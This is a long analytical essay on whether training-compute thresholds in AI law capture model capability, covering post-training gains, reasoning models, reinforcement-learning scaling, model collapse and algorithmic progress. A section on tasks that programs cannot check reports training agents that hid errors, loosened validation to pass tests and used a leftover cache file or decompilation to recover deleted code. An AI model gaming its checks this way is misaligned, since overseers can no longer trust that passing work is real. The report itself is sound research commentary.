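| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | A 6.7-billion model beat GPT-3 (175 billion) on facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: worked reasoning in the prompt | Helped PaLM (62 billion) more than growing to 540 billion did | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
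| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions and tests them | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 at coding | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | A 6-billion model beat a 175-billion one at school mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | An 8-billion model beat PaLM (540 billion) at hard mathematics | Over 67 | 10% | Unchanged |
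| Data | Orca: fine-tuning on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | A 13-billion model roughly matched ChatGPT | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that models wrote and a Python interpreter checked | Helped a 125-million model more than growing to 2.7 billion did | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

For a few enhancements, they instead estimated the gain from the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that scores proposed solutions to mathematics problems, on human judgments of every step and not just on whether the final answer was right. This raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. In the same experiments, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute did 20 points better, so the step-by-step judgments improved accuracy about as much as using 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the pretraining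 compute would.

Only the last row of the table is close to self-training in the argument's sense. It comes from Haluptzok and colleagues, who had models write coding puzzles and solutions, then fine-tuned on the solutions that ran correctly. The 0.04% covers only the training on those solutions, about 100 million tokens compared with 260 billion in pretraining. If a model of the same size had to write ten tokens for every one that passed the check, the total would still be under 0.2%. Much of the gain came from the check. In a separate experiment, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's unchecked solutions went from 7.5% to 21.5%, and with checked solutions it reached 38.2%.

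The figure of 22 is a high estimate, though, because the comparison models had no fine-tuning for coding. Davidson and colleagues expected a smaller gain over a better baseline.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that most of the enhancements it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original compute. The better-known range of 5 to 20 times comes from Epoch AI's web summary, which has the same title. Many of the underlying estimates are lower bounds, so the actual gains could be larger than that range suggests.

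### When the number misleads

A very large gain can mean that an enhancement works well, or that extra pretraining hardly helps on the test. For example, a model might score 40 on a test where each tenfold increase in pretraining compute halves the distance to a ceiling of 60. It would score 50 with ten times the compute, 55 with a hundred times and 57.5 with a thousand times. An enhancement that adds 15 points then has a gain of 100, and one that adds 17.5 points has a gain of 1,000. For an enhancement that adds 20 points or more, no C* exists and the gain has no finite value.

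Something like this probably happened with Minerva. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on a set of competition problems and estimated that the fine-tuning was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, raised the estimate to 1.2 million. They called some of these estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless cite the survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. That may be true of one mathematics test, but it is a poor guide to how much specialised data helps a model in general.

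The problem is worse for agents. A language model without scaffolding can't browse a website or run the code it writes, so no amount of pretraining would let it finish a task that requires either. A regulator worried about such tasks therefore can't look up how much pretraining compute a plain model would need to do them. Davidson and colleagues declined to give a figure for many of these cases.

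The same enhancement can also produce different gains on different tasks. Toolformer was worth more than 20 times the training compute on factual questions but gave no gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for training models to follow instructions, was worth more than 3,900 times the compute when human judges compared answers, but it didn't improve results on many standard language tests. The method had trained the model to satisfy the judges' preferences. Extra pretraining tends to help on all kinds of tasks, so a model with an enhancement worth five times the compute on one test isn't generally equivalent to a model trained with five times the compute.

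The gains also cannot be multiplied together. Multiplying those from Toolformer, chain of thought, verification and self-written puzzles would give about 100,000, enough to make a 10^21 FLOP model equal to one at the American threshold of 10^26. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when several enhancements target the same task, but few papers reported results for enhancements both separately and in combination. In one that did, Minerva, adding majority voting raised the estimated gain only from 5 to 6 on a set of school mathematics problems, but from 67 to 2,400 on university-level problems.

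The estimates also have more ordinary biases. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, which made chain of thought look better than it was, and the estimates fell when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models. Researchers also choose which tests to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a bigger model when their own method does better. I trust the survey's overall finding, that cheap enhancements can improve performance on particular tasks as much as a large increase in pretraining would, much more than any single row in the table.

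### An attempt at a forecast

The third premise of the argument requires large gains that keep growing at a predictable rate. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which makes quantitative risk assessments of frontier models, tried to find that rate by extending the 2023 survey. They wanted it because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, other people can keep adding enhancements, so an assessment made at release will soon be out of date.

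The researchers called their estimates very rough, warned that the draft contained a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities that don't rely on converting an average over many tasks into compute.

The survey couldn't establish a trend because Davidson and colleagues used one paper for each enhancement, and the papers differed in their models, tests and baselines. To measure a trend, someone would have to apply each year's best enhancements to the same models and run the same tests. The survey also measured many gains from a starting point with little or no post-training, so those gains include improvements that companies had already made when legislators picked their thresholds.

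### GPT-4o and o1

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, allow a more relevant comparison, because their predecessors had already had ordinary post-training. In a joint post with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1 at its high reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%.

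Epoch AI guessed that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It argued that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as further pretraining. In the earlier example, where tenfold compute adds 10 points, 10% more compute adds about 0.4. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model.

The post gives DeepSeek's R1-Zero as a second example, using an early estimate that its reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The share was probably much smaller, which would make R1-Zero a better example of improvement with little compute than it seemed at the time.

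### Training gains and thinking time

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 occurred both because OpenAI trained o1 differently and because o1 generates far more text per question. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to score each model with both short and long answers, but Epoch AI's comparison has only two of those four scores.

Even with all four scores, the improvement might not divide cleanly between training and longer answers. Suppose that GPT-4o scores 48 with short answers and 52 with long ones, while o1 scores 55 with short answers and 77 with long ones. (The 48 and 77 are the GPQA scores, and the 52 and 55 are invented.) Going from GPT-4o to o1 with short answers adds 7 points, and longer answers then add 22. In the other order, longer answers add only 4 points and the training adds 25. Most of the improvement comes from combining the two, so the share attributed to each depends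 on which is counted first.

There is some reason to think the real numbers follow this pattern. Goemans and colleagues note that giving earlier models more inference compute wasn't very effective, and that reinforcement learning made models better at using it. On this account, the training teaches a model to make use of a long answer, and each long answer then takes more inference compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the later gain from GPT-4o to o3, o1's successor. That is fair as long as the extra inference compute is counted as part of what the gain required.

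In other cases only the inference compute changes. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs and submits a few. With a million candidates per problem, its 300-million-parameter version beat a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this thousandfold increase in candidates was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Goemans and colleagues give newer examples. A method that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

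None of this inference compute counts towards the legal thresholds, and anyone who wants only a few answers needs little of it. The model from the earlier examples, with 100 billion active parameters, needs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP to make 64 attempts of 32,000 tokens each at one question, which is roughly one thirty-millionth of its pretraining compute. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous project can therefore easily use the longer reasoning. A company that wants to offer it to every user may not be able to, because thirty million such questions would take as much compute as pretraining did.

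The second premise, that self-training raises capability for little additional compute, holds for o1 with a qualification. The training probably took little additional compute, but some of the resulting capability appears only when the user pays for the compute to generate long answers.

### Equal pretraining, unequal models

In late 2026 the laboratories released data that show more directly how much of a model's capability comes from outside pretraining. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose work on scaling laws had helped to establish the link between compute and capability, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

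The numbers in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each company measured loss on its own data, so the losses of Claude and GPT models aren't comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
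|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which supports Epoch AI's guess that they share a base model. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index, and o3 scores another 6.5 points higher with almost the same loss. Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, with no change in loss.

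The Claude models also give a hint about the two causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points. The step from 3.5 to 3.6, which came without such a mode, added only 2.9. That is a small difference for this kind of index, since the 90% confidence intervals for o1 and o3 in Epoch AI's own version are each about 3 points wide.

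GPT-4.5 makes a rough conversion into compute possible. It was a larger model than GPT-4o, with a lower loss, and it scored 10 points higher without being a reasoning model. If OpenAI used k times as much compute to pretrain it, and if the index rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, then the gains over GPT-4o are

o1: k^(15.5/10) = k^1.55

o3: k^(22/10) = k^2.2

OpenAI hasn't published k. If it was 3, o1's improvement was worth about 5 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute and o3's about 11 times. If it was 10, the gains were worth about 35 and 160 times. These figures are only rough indications of size, because they include the effect of longer reasoning and extrapolate the line beyond the one step OpenAI took. But whatever k is, OpenAI got further by adding reasoning to a GPT-4o-class model than by pretraining a bigger one.

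In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it unlikely that post-training enhancements would let a model skip several generations of scaling and match models with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. They cited the 2023 survey in support, but its conclusion was less reassuring. Davidson and colleagues wrote there that cheap enhancements could be worth one or two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. o1 and o3 score higher on the index than GPT-4.5, so they skipped at least the one generation of scaling that it represents. A threshold set between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in pretraining compute would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger o1 and o3, unless their reinforcement learning used enough compute to carry them over it.

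It is harder to tell from a handful of models whether such gains continue. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's loss data as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, pretraining's share of progress has since recovered, as OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

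The closest match to the trend SaferAI's researchers were looking for comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models of different dates while holding constant how well their base models predict text. Their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests that progress would continue at roughly half its current pace if base models stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also includes all gains made after pretraining, such as those from longer reasoning and distillation from stronger models, so self-training's share could be much smaller.

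## Where the gains from self-training level off

The argument against a fixed compute threshold holds only if self-training keeps improving models with little compute. Three things could prevent this. Self-training may only bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, each further gain may take more compute than the last, and a model that trains on its own mistakes may get worse.

### Many attempts by the base model

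Researchers test the first possibility with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 16%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one, so its pass@1 rises to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has an 87% chance of solving the harder one, which gives a pass@100 of 93%. The trained model's pass@100 is only 50% because it never solves the harder problem.

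Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems with the models that the training had started from. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

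A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics questions it had answered correctly. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

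Even if that is right, the gains can matter a great deal to a regulator. Someone who can't tell which of 100 answers is correct gets little from a base model's pass@100. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises that of a ten-step task from 35% to 90%, so a model that learned nothing new could go from usually failing at a project to usually finishing it.

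### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, gives the figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the gain.

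Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME. One explanation is that the limit on how far each update can change the model incidentally strengthens existing tendencies, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code. Another is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a similar Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. A third group of researchers found such gains in other model families and attributes them to the strength of the model.

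The dispute is unresolved, but it is a reason to discount some of the results that used the fewest resources. The experiments with a single training problem, for example, relied heavily on a Qwen mathematics model and a version of the same test.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to probe checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. Random rewards produced high accuracy only in some runs that started from mid-training, a stage of more specialised training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Whatever the mechanism, the gain depended on how much training came before.

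### Longer runs and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours, a long run for such a small model. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model kept becoming able to solve new problems in some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but this growth levelled off in others.

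Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

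They also compared the strategies in the solutions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare strategy, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

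*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) ran a stricter test, using artificial problems in a controlled setting. The base model practically never solved the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, produced faster gains at first but then levelled off.

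Two studies of agents support the same conclusion. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, shows the average score and the best score over several attempts rising together during training. In *KARL* (2026), the best of two attempts by the trained agent beat the best of 16 by its base model. The *KARL* result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions.

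*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. To improve, a model needs the component skills of a solution and must sometimes produce a complete one. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, and a group with no successes provides no signal for reinforcement learning. In Qu's experiments with small models, some had every component skill but failed to improve because they never combined the skills correctly. A modest amount of supervised training on combining them was enough to get reinforcement learning started. The base model therefore does limit self-training, but a developer can shift that limit with some additional training.

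### Better base models gain more

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the link between pretraining and post-training in small chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were pretrained on human games, then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a program can check every move. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss almost always did better, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern, and Cursor found that lower loss was followed by higher reward in a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

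This partly supports the use of compute thresholds. If everyone used the same post-training methods, the models with the most pretraining compute would still tend to be the most capable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores of post-trained models rise more consistently with pretraining compute than the scores of base models do. Thresholds are less reliable for comparing models whose post-training methods differ in quality, for instance because the models were trained in different years.

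### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest public study of how gains from reinforcement learning depend on compute. It took more than 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and on newer chips. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

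R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best method. With that value, a third of Cmid gives 10% of the possible gain, three times Cmid gives 90%, and ten times gives 99%. Another tenfold increase in compute adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

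Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the second half.

The ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems by one method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer answers or using larger batches also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some of the levelling off results from the measure itself, because no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems.

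Short training runs give little evidence of where gains level off. Shen and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate that limit for most of their models, so they fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. Their mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that mixed in coding problems flattened out.

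Even the straight line implies diminishing returns, since each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. OpenAI's models are consistent with this. Khatri and colleagues report that o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, yet on the capability index in Kaplan's comparison, o3's gain over o1 was less than half of o1's gain over GPT-4o.

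### What laboratories now spend

A developer that starts by using a small share of compute for self-training can increase it tenfold only a few times before it exceeds pretraining compute. R1-Zero's self-training used an estimated 0.2% of its pretraining compute. Two tenfold increases would raise that to 20%, and a third would raise it to twice the pretraining compute. At that point the gains require a lot of compute, which brings the model closer to the threshold under laws that count post-training compute.

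Some companies have moved a long way in this direction. Khatri and colleagues describe a jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 similar to the one from o1 to o3. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor spent more compute on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major gains of the preceding months to growing reinforcement-learning compute. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, now does most of its work for reinforcement learning.

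In the chess experiments, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. A 28% share of total compute equals 39% of pretraining compute. In the earlier example, self-training gave a threefold gain for 1% more compute, and models pretrained with 33% to 99% of the threshold stayed under it. If self-training adds 39% instead, the top of that range falls to 72%. The range disappears only when self-training takes twice as much compute as pretraining.

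Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) shows that large gains can still require little compute. The larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. That amounts to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard approximation, which is below the EU's threshold. Xiaomi then ran about 30 steps of reinforcement learning with 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, close to the 74.0 that Xiaomi measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

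Those steps add up to between 81 and 111 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, they took around 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% to 0.5% of pretraining compute. This estimate leaves out grading, discarded attempts and the extra operations for very long texts, but even a total four times as large would be only 2% of pretraining compute. Mid-training would have needed about another 9.5 trillion tokens to take the model over the EU's threshold.

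Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the reinforcement learning. The pretraining would have cost roughly $5 million at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, so reinforcement learning may have cost about half as much as pretraining, even though it added very little to the training compute counted under the law. Idle chips probably explain much of this gap between cost and compute, as they did for R1-Zero.

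Most of the improvement over Xiaomi's previous model also came before reinforcement learning. The previous model scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, while the new one already scored 58.4 after mid-training on examples of agents at work and a short round of fine-tuning.

### When errors enter the training data

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. Suppose that 1% of human-written texts mention some rare fact, and that each new model trains only on 100 texts sampled from the previous model. The first sample has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. Over generations, the models keep common material, lose rare material and copy mistakes. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the mathematical version, in which a bell curve repeatedly estimated from its own samples shrinks to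 a single point.

How severe collapse becomes depends on what happens to the human-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, and that even a small proportion of generated data can start it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when generated data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the texts that mention the rare fact would stay in the training set. Other researchers argue that accumulating data this way only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that systematic errors in what each model learns speed up collapse.

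Most of the self-training methods described earlier avoid the worst case because they start from a model pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it written by people, and use a program to remove wrong answers. Removing wrong answers doesn't preserve variety, though. Yue and colleagues found that the range of solved problems narrowed, and Cheng and colleagues counted fewer strategies. Both results look like a mild form of the same problem.

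The protection also depends on how accurate the grader is. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right one time in 100, only 17% are. An imperfect grader therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, which are the ones a developer needs for further progress.

### Tasks that a program can't check

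Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning. Tests make code relatively easy to check, but poor work can still pass them. When Xiaomi trained without a model to grade the quality of each solution, the agents increasingly hid errors and loosened validation to pass the tests. Adding a grader led to smaller, more precise code changes. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's run.

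Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more inventive cheating. Cursor made training tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor used monitoring agents to find these cases, and such monitoring also takes more resources as the model becomes more capable.

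Xiaomi found it too difficult to design reliable rewards for long game-development projects, scientific research and robot control, so it trained separate teacher models on generated demonstrations of such work and distilled them into the main model. This can spread skills that a developer can already demonstrate, but it lacks the outside check that lets reinforcement learning on code or mathematics go beyond them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues more generally that gains depend more on the base model as the reward becomes less independent of the model being trained.

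Progress is therefore uneven across the dangers that legislators have in mind. A program can confirm that a cyberattack works, and Xiaomi's larger model scores 94.0 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing software vulnerabilities, compared with 40.0 for its predecessor. Confirming that a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen works requires physical experiments, so self-training should help less there, at least until developers can automate those experiments.

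### One gain per base model, or many

If self-training makes any new base model perform as if it had three times the pretraining compute, and further rounds add nothing, a legislature could correct for this by dividing its threshold by three. If each further round on the same base model instead multiplies the effective compute by another 1.5, no single correction would last. After four rounds, a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 10^25 FLOP without self-training (3 × 1.5^3 ≈ 10).

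The evidence so far is closer to the first case, though gains don't stop after one round. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 and then to o3 with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5. It reports that Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 52.2%. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks to train Composer 2.5, and had to keep making them harder because the model was solving most of them. It is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, rather than planning another round on Kimi K2.5.

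The gain from self-training can level off on each base model and still grow from one model to the next. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the method, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3, though it calls the scaling data thin. If self-training multiplies effective compute by 3 this year and by 5 the next, a threshold corrected for the first figure will soon be too high. How long a correction stays accurate therefore depends more on how fast the methods improve than on the number of training rounds.

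## Estimates of algorithmic progress

Developers improve every stage of training, not only self-training. Better network designs, training settings and pretraining text each lower the compute that a given capability requires. Algorithmic progress is the yearly rate at which this requirement falls. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the same drop takes less than seven months. Researchers have published estimates at both ends of this range.

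### Effective compute

Suppose that the methods of 2025 need a ninth of the compute that the methods of 2023 needed for the same score. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 then produces a model as good as one from a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Researchers call the larger number effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain since a reference date × training compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, which is the compute-equivalent gain from a whole generation of methods instead of a single enhancement. The laws count only training compute, so a model's effective compute can grow without limit while its counted compute stays the same.

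Algorithmic progress can mean how much more capable a model the leading developer could build with the same compute, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The second, called catch-up progress, can be faster because followers know that the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. It is also more relevant to compute thresholds, since the models most likely to escape a threshold by using less compute come from followers.

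### Adding time to a scaling law

Most discussions start from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who in *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they had the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the date, and a measure of how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. They began with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which treats model size and data separately:

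L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time even if the real ones don't:

N_eff = N × e^(n × t)

D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. The rates are fitted to best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d and doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

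Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They tested around 90 versions of their formula before choosing one. They also found that growth in compute improved models more over the period than better methods did.

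That interval now looks too narrow. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho, the study's first author, gave an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for the same study after an update to its data. He also conceded that the study's formula treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date, although some developers are clearly better than others. If the better ones also use more compute, the fit can attribute gains from their methods to compute. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this problem could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which on a logarithmic scale would reduce threefold growth a year to 1.13-fold.

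### The cheapest model at each score

A simpler method measures how fast the compute required to reach a given benchmark score falls, without a formula for how loss depends on model size and data. The researcher lists the models that reached the score in order of release, keeps each one that used less compute than all the earlier ones, and fits a line to those models to estimate the rate. If the first model to score 40 used 10^25 FLOP and another reached 40 a year later with 10^24, the required compute for that score fell tenfold in a year.

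MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI and favours strict limits on it. Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, to estimate a separate rate of progress for each score level. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

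Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. At one score level, the fitted rate was about 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI traces an even more extreme result to two models released about a month apart. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold saving every month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. A likelier explanation than such rapid progress is that xAI had used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Outliers like these affect the median (16) less than the weighted average (60), which is a reason to take the median more seriously.

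The table shows the main estimates in Ho's review. It includes two statistical studies from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Ho with a larger group. Each rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
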